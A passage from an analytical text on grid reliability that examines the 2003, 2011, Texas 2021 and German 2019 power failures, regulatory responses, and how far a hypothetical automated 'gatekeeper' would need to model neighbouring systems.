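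The estimator needs an accurate record of which lines are working. Suppose three identical lines carry 600 megawatts between two substations, 200 on each. One line fails, and the meters on the other two rise to 300 megawatts each. If the model still lists the third line as in service, that line must also carry 300 megawatts in the model, because identical lines between the same points share the flow equally. The modeled total is then 900 megawatts, but meters inside the substations show only 600 passing through. No set of voltages fits all the readings, so the estimator produces a poor estimate or none, and the contingency analysis lacks a sound starting point.

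MISO normally ran its estimator every five minutes. At about 12:15 on the day of the blackout, the estimator's error was too large because a line had gone out of service and nobody had linked the line's status to the software. An analyst corrected the status by hand and had a good result by 13:00. But he had switched off the automatic runs while he worked, and went to lunch without switching them back on.

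MISO's staff noticed at about 14:40 and restarted the runs, but the estimator failed again, this time because of the Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio, which had hit a tree at 14:02. The line belonged to Dayton Power and Light, in PJM's area. MISO's model included it, but had no automatic link to update the line's status when it failed. At 15:09 a MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer that the line was working, and the engineer kept trying to make the model fit until about 15:29, when the operator telephoned PJM. The contingency analysis worked again at 15:41, when FirstEnergy was already losing its third major line.

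NERC had a shared system for reporting outages but set no deadline for entering them. Some companies updated it once a day, and MISO found no entry for the Stuart–Atlanta line when it checked.

The Task Force found that losing this line had no significant effect on flows or voltages in FirstEnergy's grid. An operator concerned only with Cleveland could have left the line out of its model under an influence test like the one European operators now use. MISO had to include it because it affected flows elsewhere in MISO's region. One wrong line status then disabled MISO's whole calculation, including the part that covered Cleveland.

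Boundary creep therefore adds chances for error as well as modelling work, since the data for each added line can be wrong. A gatekeeper that relied on MISO's estimator would have had to block proposals for most of that afternoon or use an old estimate. A separate model of northern Ohio, with measured flows at its edges, might have kept running, though it would have predicted neighbouring grids' reactions less accurately.

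### What FirstEnergy could not see

FirstEnergy should not have needed MISO's warning, because the trouble was in its own grid. Its alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14, and its operators didn't realise for more than an hour. They took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing had changed. FirstEnergy's computers kept collecting mostly valid data and sending it to MISO and AEP, so both were receiving better information about the grid than FirstEnergy's own operators were using. At 14:32 AEP called to report that a line between the two companies had disconnected and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it and dismissed the report.

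At 15:05 the grid could still have survived any one of more than 800 failures that investigators later tested. Then three major lines failed within 37 minutes:

| Line | Time of failure | Loading, as a share of its emergency rating |
|---|---|---|
| Harding–Chamberlin | 15:05 | 44% |
| Hanna–Juniper | 15:32 | 88% |
| Star–South Canton | 15:41 | 93% |

All three lines touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. After the first line failed, the grid no longer met the N−1 rule. FirstEnergy didn't know the line was out and didn't run a contingency analysis, which it didn't do routinely.

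A gatekeeper would have struggled to foresee these failures. Its model would probably have allowed each line its full rated load, so its verifier could have proved that a plan was safe even if it put 90% of that load on a line about to hit a tree. A better model of the neighbouring grids would not have helped, because the trees stood on FirstEnergy's own routes. The trees were also a common cause of the failures, which testing one failure at a time can't reveal.

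The companies also used different limits for Sammis–Star, the line whose loss later started the cascade. FirstEnergy used an emergency limit of 1,310 megavolt-amperes, a measure of loading close to megawatts, while MISO, PJM and AEP used 1,076. As with the relay settings in Germany in 2006, sharing one number would have resolved the discrepancy, and no company would have needed to model another's grid.

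### How the blackout spread

As each line failed, its power moved to the remaining lines and to lower-voltage lines, which also began to fail. The Sammis–Star line disconnected just before 16:06. The Task Force identifies this as the point after which nobody could have prevented the cascade.

Protective relays then spread the outage. Many of them disconnect a line when low voltage and high current suggest a short circuit, but a badly overloaded line in a failing grid can produce the same readings. Some relays were also set to detect faults well beyond the end of their own line, as a backup, and these relays disconnected lines that had no fault.

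The failures spread through western Ohio and north into Michigan, cutting the routes that had brought power from the south and west. Power for eastern Michigan and northern Ohio surged the other way round Lake Erie, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario, until the relays cut that route too. The north-eastern United States and eastern Ontario were cut off from the rest of the eastern grid and had too little generation. The area broke into smaller islands, most of which lost power. By 16:13, seven minutes after Sammis–Star failed, 508 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down.

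The cascade stopped partly because the swings in voltage and current weakened with distance. Dense, high-voltage networks to the south and east absorbed them, while the failures advanced through areas with fewer lines. In the fading calculation, the fraction r passed on by each system was above one in some directions and below one in others. Québec was almost unaffected because its links to its neighbours were mainly direct-current, which pass on such swings less readily. An operator next to such a link can use a fairly simple interface assumption, but gets less automatic help from the other side when a power station fails.

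### Powers that nobody used

FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have given MISO full powers as its coordinator, but the Task Force concluded that MISO should have issued directives anyway, as NERC's policies required.

Staff at FirstEnergy, MISO, PJM and AEP all had the authority to order emergency measures, including cutting off customers. They didn't use it because they didn't know, or didn't understand, how bad conditions were. Cutting enough demand around Cleveland in time would have kept the blackout from spreading beyond northern Ohio.

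At 15:35 AEP asked PJM to prepare a 350-megawatt cut in power trades to relieve the Star–South Canton line. Such cuts usually took 30 to 60 minutes to work, and the line failed six minutes after the request. Even with more time, the cut would have achieved little, because most of the power on the line was serving local customers. AEP and PJM had not foreseen the overload because their earlier analysis covered too few of FirstEnergy's lines. As in Germany three years later, better knowledge of the grid would have helped more than stronger powers.

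### Eleven minutes in 2011

The blackout of 8 September 2011 began with the kind of event the N−1 rule is meant to cover. A single 500-kilovolt line developed a fault and disconnected during maintenance work, according to *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout Causes and Recommendations* (Mirheydar, 2012). Its power moved onto the lower-voltage networks alongside it, where voltages dropped and equipment overloaded. Lines and generators disconnected one after another, and automatic schemes cut off customers and separated parts of the grid.

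According to the *FERC/NERC Staff Report on the September 8, 2011 Blackout* (2012), the collapse lasted 11 minutes. FERC, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, regulates transmission between US states. About 2.7 million customers lost power in Arizona, southern California and Baja California, Mexico, including the whole San Diego area. NERC's *September 2011 Southwest Blackout Event* describes how sewage pumping stations lost power and spills closed beaches.

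Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NERC Release Report on the September 2011 Blackout* (2012) lists several faults that investigators found in the operators' models. Operators had not updated the neighbouring networks in the models they used to study the next day. They also couldn't see those networks properly in real time. A next-day study with outdated data can treat an out-of-service line as available, as E.ON Netz's forecast did in 2006.

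Operators also failed to recognise consistently that equipment below 100 kilovolts could endanger the main grid. When a large line fails, it takes much less extra power to overload a small line beside it than to overload another large one. An operator whose studies included every large line in the western states could therefore still have missed the danger. Operators may have left small lines out because they carry little power on a normal day and each one adds to the work of a study.

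The operators had also not studied how their automatic protection schemes would interact. Such schemes can be part of the interface between two grids, but a model of only the wires omits them. A device that separates the grids to protect one removes a source of power from the other.

### Voluntary policies become law

The Task Force's top priority was to make reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties for violations. Congress made NERC's standards enforceable in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. NERC, since renamed the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the standards, and FERC approves them for the United States. The first enforceable standards took effect in 2007, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

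Under these standards, a reliability coordinator must monitor its own area, any smaller equipment it identifies as necessary, and as much of neighbouring coordinators' areas as it needs to detect dangerous overloads. It must also make sure that someone assesses the state of its grid at least every 30 minutes. What its model covers therefore depends on what could cause trouble, as in Europe.

The coordinator can list the data it needs, and the operators and owners covered by the standards must supply that data. It can also issue binding operating instructions, for example to reduce a power station's output or cut off customers. The recipient may refuse only if the instruction is physically impossible or would break safety, equipment or legal requirements. A utility can no longer weaken a coordinator's powers by staying out of an agreement, as FirstEnergy had.

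FERC and NERC also changed which equipment the standards cover by redefining the bulk electric system. The old definition generally covered equipment at 100 kilovolts or more, but let regions vary it. The council for the north-east used a test based on each element's effect on the grid, and FERC objected that the results were inconsistent and left out important lines. The new definition, which took effect in 2014, includes transmission equipment at 100 kilovolts or more unless it falls within an exclusion, such as that for certain lines that serve only local customers. Owners and regulators can also ask NERC to add or remove individual elements.

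A fixed voltage threshold is easier to enforce than an influence test because two engineers will always agree on whether equipment meets it. But some of the equipment that overloaded in 2011 belonged to a 92-kilovolt network, so the automatic 100-kilovolt threshold would have excluded it. The exceptions and the duty to monitor necessary smaller equipment cover such cases only if somebody recognises the danger beforehand. FERC had ordered the redefinition in November 2010, so the 2011 blackout can't have prompted it.

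| Change | Effect on models | Effect on data | Effect on power to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Policy Act of 2005 | Indirect, through standards | Indirect, through standards | Regulators can penalise violations |
| Wide-area view | Coordinators must look beyond their own areas | None directly | None |
| Coordinators' data lists | Supply what wider models need | Companies must provide the data | None |
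| Operating instructions | None | None | Coordinators can order action in real time |
| 100-kilovolt definition | More uniform coverage of equipment | Owners of covered equipment must meet data rules | Brings more companies under binding standards |

### Data centres that disconnect together

Grid operators have usually treated demand as something to forecast, because millions of small customers rarely act together, but large computing sites can. EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* explains that these sites' backup power, cooling and protection equipment can disconnect or restore demand during a brief disturbance, perhaps too quickly for planning models to capture. A short circuit lowers the voltage across a district, so many sites can switch to their batteries within the same few seconds. The grid then has too much generation, and its frequency and voltage rise.

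In July 2024 a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia led data centres to drop about 1,500 megawatts in this way. Utility Dive reports such events in both the eastern and Texas grids since 2022. NERC (2026) acknowledged that planning studies had not predicted the losses.

NERC examined about 33,282 megawatts of data-centre demand and found that models couldn't predict how 25,504 megawatts of it, or 77%, would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. A gatekeeper could assume that any of these sites might disconnect at any moment. That assumption would be sound only if it also covered how quickly the sites might reconnect, and it could be too broad to be useful in a district full of data centres.

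In September 2025, NERC asked grid companies about their preparations, and it found their procedures inadequate. On 4 May 2026 it issued its third Level 3 alert, the highest grade. The alert sets out seven actions. According to Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors*, they include detailed models of computing loads, system studies, fast recording of faults and analysis of whether sites can stay connected through a disturbance.

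The alert applied to planners, transmission companies and operators, including reliability coordinators, but not to the data centres themselves. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says these companies must implement the actions in the alert. But *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says the actions are not mandatory and that nobody can be penalised for failing to carry them out. The companies did have to answer 33 questions by 3 August. On the law firm's reading, NERC could compel grid companies to provide data but could only recommend action, which fits the legal difference between an alert and a standard. The grid companies then had to get the models from their customers, using whatever leverage their connection agreements gave them.

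To close that gap, FERC ordered NERC on 16 July 2026 to file mandatory standards for computing loads by the end of the year, along with rule changes to register the companies responsible for those loads (National Law Review, *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers*, 2026). Registration would make a data centre directly answerable to NERC. Congress had arguably allowed for this in 2005, since the law covers "all users, owners and operators" of the main grid. But *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that regulators had generally treated demand as an input to the rules, and that this may be FERC's first attempt to bring a class of customers under them.

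The proposed standards passed their final industry ballot in October. They would apply to computing loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The standards need FERC's approval to become binding.

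A size limit has the same weakness as a cut-off for small influences. Thirty sites of 49 megawatts each would be exempt from the standards, but if one voltage dip disconnected them all at once, the grid would lose 1,470 megawatts of demand, about as much as it lost in Virginia. A lower limit would cover more of these sites and bring many more companies under federal rules.

Regulators could avoid some of the modelling by requiring large sites to stay connected through voltage dips, as generators commonly must. Like the limit on the importer's swing in the reserve example, this would keep the model small by giving somebody more authority. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, objects to rules that single out one kind of customer. The case for treating data centres separately rests on how fast and how closely together they disconnect, rather than on size alone, since a steelworks can also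 be a very large customer.

### Weak compliance as a rival explanation

Wider models may have had little to do with the binding powers. On this view, the rules before 2003 were mostly good enough, but companies broke them because nobody could punish them, so Congress introduced penalties.

After the 2003 blackout, NERC identified seven violations of its policies: four by FirstEnergy, two by MISO and one by MISO and PJM jointly. Those policies already required coordinators to monitor surrounding areas and to model boundaries well enough to catch problems that crossed them. But NERC's money came from regional councils that depended on the companies it oversaw, and a company that failed an audit didn't have to fix anything. An expert panel had recommended mandatory standards to the US energy secretary in 1998, when new competition between power companies was making voluntary cooperation less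 dependable.

The timing also weakens the boundary-creep argument. MISO still considered its estimator and contingency analysis to be under development in August 2003, so legislators can't have given coordinators more power because a wide model had succeeded. The influence may have run mostly the other way, with binding rules making it possible to demand the data that a wide model needs.

But compliance and modelling are hard to separate, because several of the violations were failures to model. MISO used out-of-date data for live decisions, and FirstEnergy didn't use its estimator or contingency analysis. The Task Force also criticised some of the policies as vague, so enforcing them as written would not have been enough. The 2011 blackout supports that criticism, because operators were still planning with outdated models of their neighbours four years after standards became mandatory.

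The compliance explanation is weakest for data centres, which had no NERC standards of their own to break. Planners found they couldn't predict how these customers would behave, and regulators then sought direct authority over those customers, which is the order the boundary-creep argument predicts. But the disturbances came before the modelling effort, and regulators might have wanted rules for sites that can drop 1,500 megawatts at once even if planners had modelled them perfectly.

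## Gas, weather and electricity in Texas and Britain

The blackouts of 2003 and 2006 spread from one power grid to another. The Texas power failure of February 2021 involved two systems outside the power grid, the weather and the gas network. The grid operator's efforts to save the grid made the gas shortage somewhat worse.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. Only direct-current links join that grid to its neighbours, and in 2021 they could bring in little more than 1,000 megawatts. The fullest account of the failure is FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021). It also covers areas to the north and east, where two other operators, MISO and the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), had to cut off customers in the same cold spell.

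### The night of 15 February

Demand reached a winter record of 69,871 megawatts at 8 p.m. on 14 February, as temperatures fell towards −14°C in Austin and −12°C in Houston. Power stations had been failing all week, and after midnight they failed faster than ERCOT could replace their output.

North American grids run at 60 hertz. ERCOT ordered the first cut to customers' power, 1,000 megawatts, at 1:20 a.m., but the frequency soon began to fall again and was below 59.4 hertz by 1:51. Below that level, relays at many power stations start a nine-minute timer. If the frequency had stayed there for all nine minutes, the relays would have disconnected about 17,000 megawatts of generation, which could have blacked out the whole grid.

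The frequency reached its lowest point, 59.304 hertz, at about 1:54 a.m. ERCOT kept ordering larger cuts, which brought the frequency back above 59.4 hertz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds. The cuts reached 10,500 megawatts by 2 a.m. and had peaked at 20,000 by that evening. They lasted nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, because the cuts were so deep that local companies had few circuits left to rotate them through.

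Texas's final death toll was 246 (Svitek, 2022), and close to two-thirds of the victims died of hypothermia. FERC and NERC had used an earlier figure of 210. The final toll is probably low, since the state health department counted a death only if a medical certifier had linked it to the storm (Texas DSHS, 2021).

### Why the power stations failed

FERC and NERC traced the causes of 4,124 failures between 8 and 20 February, in which generating units stopped, lost part of their output or could not start.

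| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Frozen equipment | 44.2% |
| Gas supply | 27.3% |
| Other fuel problems | 4.1% |
| Mechanical or electrical faults | 21.1% |
| Everything else | 3.3% |

These shares cover the whole area that the cold affected, and a small failure counts the same as a large one. In ERCOT's area, frozen equipment caused about 48% of the failures. The mechanical and electrical faults also became more common as the temperature fell.

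Much of the freezing happened in small parts. Many power stations in the southern United States have no building around the boiler and turbine, because the equipment would overheat in summer. Sensing lines are thin tubes of water that carry pressure to the instruments that control the plant. When the water freezes, the instruments give false readings and the controls reduce output or shut the unit down. One failed pressure instrument cut a Texas coal unit from 932 megawatts to 360. Ice on the blades also stopped wind turbines.

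To find these weaknesses, ERCOT needed to know more about the power stations in its own grid. A better model of the gas network would not have revealed them. The information that the stations' owners had given ERCOT was unreliable. About 82% of the companies that had declared themselves ready for winter had at least one unit fail because something froze. Four in five of the freezing failures happened at temperatures that the unit's stated design should have withstood. A gatekeeper that took those design temperatures as limits would have reached the wrong answer even though its proof was valid.

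### How power cuts reduced the gas supply

Gas wells in Texas bring up water along with the gas, and in severe cold the water freezes and blocks the flow. Icy roads also keep away the lorries that empty the water tanks, and a well shuts itself down when its tank is full. Gas production in Texas fell by about 70% from its January average. The gas shortage and the power shortage then fed each other:

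1. Cold stopped gas wells and disabled power stations directly.
2. Less gas reached the gas-fired stations that were still able to run.
3. ERCOT told local network companies to cut demand, and they chose which circuits to switch off.
4. Some of those circuits supplied wells and gas-processing plants, which stopped.
5. Even less gas reached the power stations.

Local companies keep lists of critical customers, such as hospitals, whose circuits they try not to cut. Most of the gas production and processing sites that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on those lists. The state's application form for critical status had said that it didn't apply to "field services", which may have discouraged gas producers from applying. ERCOT hadn't foreseen the problem because it set the total amount of power to cut but did not choose the circuits.

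The feedback loop between gas and electricity caused only a small part of the disaster. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems, 60% had them before ERCOT cut off any customers. Over the whole period, loss of power accounted for 21% to 24% of the fall in gas production, including outages from power lines that the storm brought down. At gas-processing plants, the share of losses due to lack of power rose from 15% on 14 February to 21% on 17 February, after two days of cuts.

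These figures give an estimate of the feedback fraction g, the part of a loss that comes back after one trip round the loop. If gas supply caused 27.3% of the failures and missing power caused at most 24% of the gas shortage, then g was at most about 0.065, and the loop would have made the original loss up to about 7% larger. The estimate is crude because it counts failures instead of megawatts and treats a region larger than Texas as one system.

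A milder freeze could have a higher g, because cutting the power to a well that has already frozen loses no gas. The severe cold in 2021 therefore made the danger look smaller than it was. If the wells had kept flowing while the power stations failed, the same power cuts would have stopped much more gas.

A gatekeeper could have broken the loop without a model of the gas network. It would have needed a list of the circuits supplying gas sites that the power stations relied on, and a rule against cutting those circuits. Two network companies in SPP's area did much the same. They phoned the gas companies and either left on the circuits supplying their sites or confirmed that the sites had their own generators.

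Another fix was to make fuel contracts firmer. Many gas-fired stations had contracts for fuel or pipeline space that let the seller deliver nothing when gas was short. Only 29% of the units that had fuel trouble held firm contracts for both. Planners had still counted such stations at full output. In SPP's area, they expected nearly 30,000 megawatts from gas, but fuel problems removed more than half of it at the worst point. Many pipeline companies said they had met all their firm commitments.

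### The scenario that ERCOT left out

Before each winter, ERCOT tested whether it would have enough generation under several unfavourable conditions. It expected peak demand of 57,699 megawatts in a normal winter and 67,208 in an extreme one. FERC and NERC report how much generation would have been left over in each case, and they also calculated this for one combination of conditions that ERCOT had not included.

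| Scenario for winter 2020/21 | Capacity left over |
|---|---|
| Normal peak, typical outages, very little wind | 10,919 MW |
| Extreme peak, typical outages | 5,892 MW |
| Extreme peak, extreme outages | 1,352 MW |
| Extreme peak, extreme outages, very little wind (not in ERCOT's assessment) | −3,927 MW |

ERCOT could have calculated the bottom row by subtracting the 5,279 megawatts of wind lost in one of its scenarios from the reserves left in another, which assumed extreme demand and outages. Even before that subtraction, its worst case left reserves below the 2,300 megawatts at which it would expect to declare an emergency.

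The individual limits were also far too low. FERC and NERC estimated that demand on 15 February would have been 76,819 megawatts if nobody had been cut off, 9,611 more than the extreme forecast. ERCOT's extreme scenario allowed for 13,953 megawatts of outages, but outages actually averaged 34,000 for more than two days. Wind output was closer to the forecast. It averaged 3,100 megawatts during the three days of cuts, above the 1,791 in the low-wind scenario, though it fell to about 500 at one point.

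ERCOT's extreme demand figure was a level that demand had a 10% chance of exceeding, and outages had a 5% chance of exceeding the outage figure. Demand and outages would both exceed these levels about once in 200 years if they were independent, but as often as once in 20 years if the same cold spells caused both.

The separate worst cases were too mild, so adding them together would not have been enough either. ERCOT based its demand forecast on past winters, most of which were not very cold. A severe frost triggers electric heaters that stay off in an ordinary cold spell, so demand climbs faster than those records suggest.

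A better method starts from the common cause. The operator picks a severe event, such as three days at −15°C with ice, and estimates demand, gas supply, wind output and plant failures for those same three days. The operator needs a record of how each system behaves in cold, but not a model of their internal workings. The method's main weakness is limited evidence, since a region may have only two or three such events on record.

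After the failure, ERCOT added more extreme scenarios to its tests, which one of its managers said was meant to restore trust in its assessments (Utility Dive). But the highest demand in its assessment for the following winter was 72,772 megawatts (S&P Global, 2021), still about 4,000 megawatts below the demand estimate for February 2021.

### Two kinds of neighbour

A gatekeeper needs only a weather forecast with a margin for error, because the grid doesn't affect the weather. ERCOT could cut off a million homes without changing the temperature. But the gatekeeper must consider the weather's effects on other systems together, because one cold front can lower the gas supply, ice the turbines and raise demand on the same night.

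Gas supply responds to what the grid operator does. A fixed range for gas deliveries based on past records, however wide, could fail as soon as the operator cut power to the wells. The gatekeeper needs either a limit on how far deliveries can fall in response, or a restriction on the operator's actions that prevents the fall. It is usually easier to prove that the restriction holds, because the operator controls its own actions.

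In February 2021 the cold and the power cuts both reduced the gas supply in Texas. A gatekeeper that modelled only the effect of the power cuts on gas would have missed most of the lost supply. If it had modelled only the weather, it would have approved power cuts that made the shortage worse.

Links to distant grids gave SPP and MISO some protection against the cold. An average of 20,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable in SPP's area for more than four days, and an average of 14,500 in the southern part of MISO's area for two days. The weather was milder further east, and imports from there into MISO's area, some of which went on to SPP, peaked at nearly 13,000 megawatts. At the worst point SPP cut off 2,718 megawatts of demand, and MISO cut off 700 for lack of generation and made larger cuts to protect overloaded lines. Texas was short of power for longer and could import hardly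 any. A link to a distant grid gives the gatekeeper another system to model, but it also makes the grid less exposed to any one storm.

### Two regulators for one supply chain

NERC's binding reliability standards cover the power industry but not gas wells, so much of the remedy had to come from the state. In 2021 the Texas legislature passed Senate Bill 3, which required a map of the electricity supply chain, including the gas sites that power stations depend on. The bill divided the new powers between two existing regulators.

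The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates oil and gas, received the power over gas facilities. Sites that are on the map and directly serve gas-fired power stations must prepare to operate in a weather emergency and accept inspections. If a site fails repeatedly, its owner must pay for an independent assessment, and the commission can order the owner to carry out the recommendations. The Public Utility Commission of Texas received similar authority over power stations. In October 2021 it ordered their owners to take specific steps by 1 December, such as enclosing sensors and repairing insulation.

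The two commissions also had to write joint rules on which gas sites count as critical. Only a site that is prepared to operate in a weather emergency qualifies. Protecting the power supply of a well that will freeze anyway would leave other customers without electricity for no benefit. The arrangement works like an assume-guarantee contract, in which the gas company promises to keep producing in the cold and the network company promises to try to keep its power on.

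Protecting more gas sites from power cuts may leave other districts without power for longer. At least a quarter of ERCOT's demand must stay on circuits that automatic devices can disconnect if the frequency collapses. Cuts of 20,000 megawatts took roughly another quarter of what demand would otherwise have been. Hospitals, gas sites and all other critical customers have to fit into the remaining half, which the companies also need for rotating the cuts.

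ERCOT gained more say over power stations than over gas. Before 2021 it visited 75 to 80 generating units a year. It could check whether a unit was following its winter plan, but found it hard to judge whether the plan was any good. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) describes at least 450 inspections of power stations and transmission equipment in a single winter. The law also provided for reserve power that can stay available during a gas shortage, from plants that keep fuel on site, can switch to another fuel or have supplies arranged for several days.

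The operator discovered that it depended on gas, then obtained better information about that dependence and some insurance against it. A separate body received the power to give orders to gas companies. This works only if the bodies keep each other informed. If a gas company builds a new processing plant and nobody adds it to the map, the local network company may cut power to the plant without knowing what the plant does.

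### Later winters

Texas has had several cold spells since Winter Storm Uri in 2021 without a repeat of that year's power cuts. The wider record, most of it from POWER's *Five Winters After Uri*, shows fewer customers cut off even though large amounts of generation still failed.

| Cold spell | Area | Generation unavailable at the worst point | Customers cut off by operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Texas and south-central states | 61,305 MW | 23,418 MW |
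| December 2022 | Eastern grid | 90,500 MW | 5,400 MW, in the south-east |
| January 2025 | Eastern and Texas grids | 71,022 MW | None |

The outage figures cover different areas, so they don't show a trend. Operators also avoided ordering power cuts in the storms of January 2024, according to FERC's *System Performance Review of the January 2024 Arctic Storms* (2024). NERC found that the gas industry met record demand in January 2025 with only minor falls in production.

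In the most recent test, in January 2026, ERCOT reported no emergency alert and no system-wide outage. It credited the inspections, larger reserves, batteries and extra fuel stored at some power stations. But demand was lower than it had forecast, because cloud kept parts of the state slightly warmer and many schools and businesses closed. ERCOT also had federal help available under an order that ran from 24 to 27 January (Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Secure Texas Grid*, 2026).

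FERC found in September 2026 that neither the gas nor the electricity system had suffered significant disruption nationwide in the winter of 2025/26. Howland (2026), in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, reported that better preparation and transfers of power between regions had helped to avoid planned blackouts. NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, however, called the January storm a near miss and told Congress that a larger, longer or colder one might have had a very different outcome.

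Gas wells still freeze. Goggin (2026), in testimony to Congress, cited figures from the grid operator PJM showing that national gas production fell by about 10 billion cubic feet a day in the 2026 storm. In 2021 and 2022 it had fallen by about 20 billion. The smaller loss may reflect better protection or less severe cold, and the national total can't be used to tell how much of any improvement came from the Texas rules. A proper test of the gas rules would require another week as cold as the one in 2021. The evidence is stronger for power stations, where regulators can point to specific inspections and repairs.

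### Britain's National Energy System Operator

Britain deliberately widened its operator's remit. The Energy Act 2023 provided for one public body to run the electricity system and plan for electricity and gas together, and the National Energy System Operator (NESO) took on that role in October 2024. Its predecessor belonged to National Grid, which owns power lines in England and Wales, and the government wanted an operator with no financial interest in what anyone builds.

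NESO's remit lets it model both the gas and electricity systems. It forecasts gas supply and demand, assesses whether the national pipelines can carry what the country will need, and compares ways to fill any gap. Because gas-fired power stations appear in both sets of forecasts, NESO can assess how much gas they would need on a cold, windless evening and whether the pipelines could deliver it while homes were also using gas for heating. The government intends to add hydrogen pipeline and storage planning to NESO's remit.

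The Act also lets NESO require licensed energy companies, including gas companies, to supply information that it reasonably needs for its work, and the energy regulator, Ofgem, can enforce the request. In 2021, ERCOT had to work from lists that left out most gas sites. NESO could demand a list that included them, although it would still have to realise that it needed one.

NESO can only advise on gas investment. It may recommend a new compressor or the closure of a pipeline, but Ofgem decides how much of the cost the network's owner may recover from customers, and ministers set the policy. For electricity, however, NESO instructs power stations and batteries every day.

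National Gas owns and still runs the national gas transmission network. It operates the compressors, keeps the pressure within limits and balances the flow of gas each day. In a gas emergency, it can order large users to stop taking gas so that homes stay supplied, and gas-fired power stations are among the largest users. National Gas could therefore legally shut down part of the generation NESO depends on. NESO can prepare by finding out how much capacity it might lose and how much warning it would get, and by holding reserve that doesn't burn gas.

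NESO is the clearest case so far of a body that models much more than it can control. It is new, though, and has not faced a week like the one Texas had in 2021. A serious gas shortage might persuade Parliament that NESO should also make the decisions, since it has the wider view. NESO could also gain influence without any action by Parliament. If Ofgem regularly funds what NESO recommends and rejects what NESO opposes, National Gas will have little reason to propose anything else.

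## Electricity markets and Germany's shortfalls of June 2019

Electricity traders, unlike the weather, respond to what a grid operator does, because the operator's rules affect what they earn. On three days in June 2019, the power shortfall on Germany's grid exceeded the reserves its operators held, although the country had enough generation to cover demand. The regulator later concluded that one of the causes was the formula it had set for what companies were charged.

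### From a trade to a flow of power

An electricity trade doesn't itself move any power. Suppose a trader buys 100 megawatts from a power station for 11:45 to 12:00 and sells them to a supplier. The companies enter the trade in their schedules, but the physical flow matches those schedules only if the station runs as promised and the supplier's customers use as much as the supplier expected. If the trader instead sells power that nobody will generate, and fills the gap with a generation forecast it can't meet, the schedules still look balanced. The customers draw the power anyway, so the grid operator has to get it from another source.

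German companies that trade or supply power keep an account, called a balancing group, of what they put into the grid and take out. The law requires them to balance it every quarter-hour. When a company falls short, the grid operator supplies the missing energy and charges the company the imbalance price. A gatekeeper could treat this obligation as an interface assumption and expect the market's total imbalance to be no larger than honest forecasting errors would explain.

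The assumption depends on the imbalance price. Suppose a supplier finds it is 20 megawatt-hours short for the next quarter of an hour, an average of 80 megawatts, and the market price is €500 per megawatt-hour.

| What the company does | Imbalance price of €300 | Imbalance price of €600 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the missing 20 MWh in the market | Pays €10,000 | Pays €10,000 |
| Stays short | Pays €6,000 | Pays €12,000 |
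| Sells a further 20 MWh that it doesn't have | Gains €4,000 | Loses €2,000 |

At €300, the supplier saves €4,000 by breaking its obligation, and a trader with no customers can make the same amount by selling power it doesn't have. If 50 companies each leave a gap of this size, the grid is short by 4,000 megawatts. At €600, none of them has a reason to do it.

The operator calculates the exact imbalance price only afterwards, so a company that stays short takes a risk. The risk was modest in Germany. According to *Beschluss BK6-19-217* (2019), a decision by the German energy regulator Bundesnetzagentur, companies could predict the price fairly well from published data and even buy a forecast of it.

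### Three days in June

On 12 June 2019 the shortage exceeded the operators' 2,898 megawatts of reserve from about 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. It peaked at about 9,700 megawatts between 11:45 and noon, more than three times the reserve. The operators used all their reserve, cut the supply of large customers that had agreed to be interrupted, bought power on the exchange and called on neighbouring countries. These measures covered about 7,500 megawatts. Automatic frequency reserves across Europe helped make up the rest.

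The shortage also exceeded the reserve on 6 and 25 June. In their first analysis, *Systembilanzabweichung 06.06.19, 12.06.19, 25/26.06.19* (2019), Germany's four system operators blamed a mixture of weather and trading.

| Day | Forecasting errors | Incentive to balance | Other circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June | Large, mostly in wind power | Absent | Fast-moving storm front |
| 12 June | Large, mostly in wind power | Absent | Storm front, and the main exchange closed for part of the morning |
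| 25 June | None of any size | Absent | About 7,000 MW still available on the market |

The figure for available capacity on 25 June comes from the German government's answer to a parliamentary question, *Gefährdung der Versorgungssicherheit durch Engpässe in der Stromerzeugung* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2019). It makes 25 June the most informative of the three days, because the grid ran short even though the forecasts were good and companies could have bought more power. That shortfall is hard to explain without the price incentive.

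On the other two days the explanations probably worked together. A forecasting error leaves many companies short at once, and as they all try to buy, the market price rises above the imbalance price. The companies that haven't yet bought then have a reason to stop buying. The government said that errors in renewable forecasts couldn't account for the June shortages, which is difficult to reconcile with the operators' analysis. Bundesnetzagentur said more cautiously that such errors alone couldn't explain the size and length of the shortages.

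The regulator also dismissed the closure of the exchange on 12 June as an explanation, because the exchange had announced the maintenance beforehand, companies could still trade directly with each other, and the closure came before the serious shortage. The closure did come before the peak, but trading resumed only at 10:45, when the shortage had exceeded the reserve for about 45 minutes. The closure may therefore have made the first part of the shortage worse.

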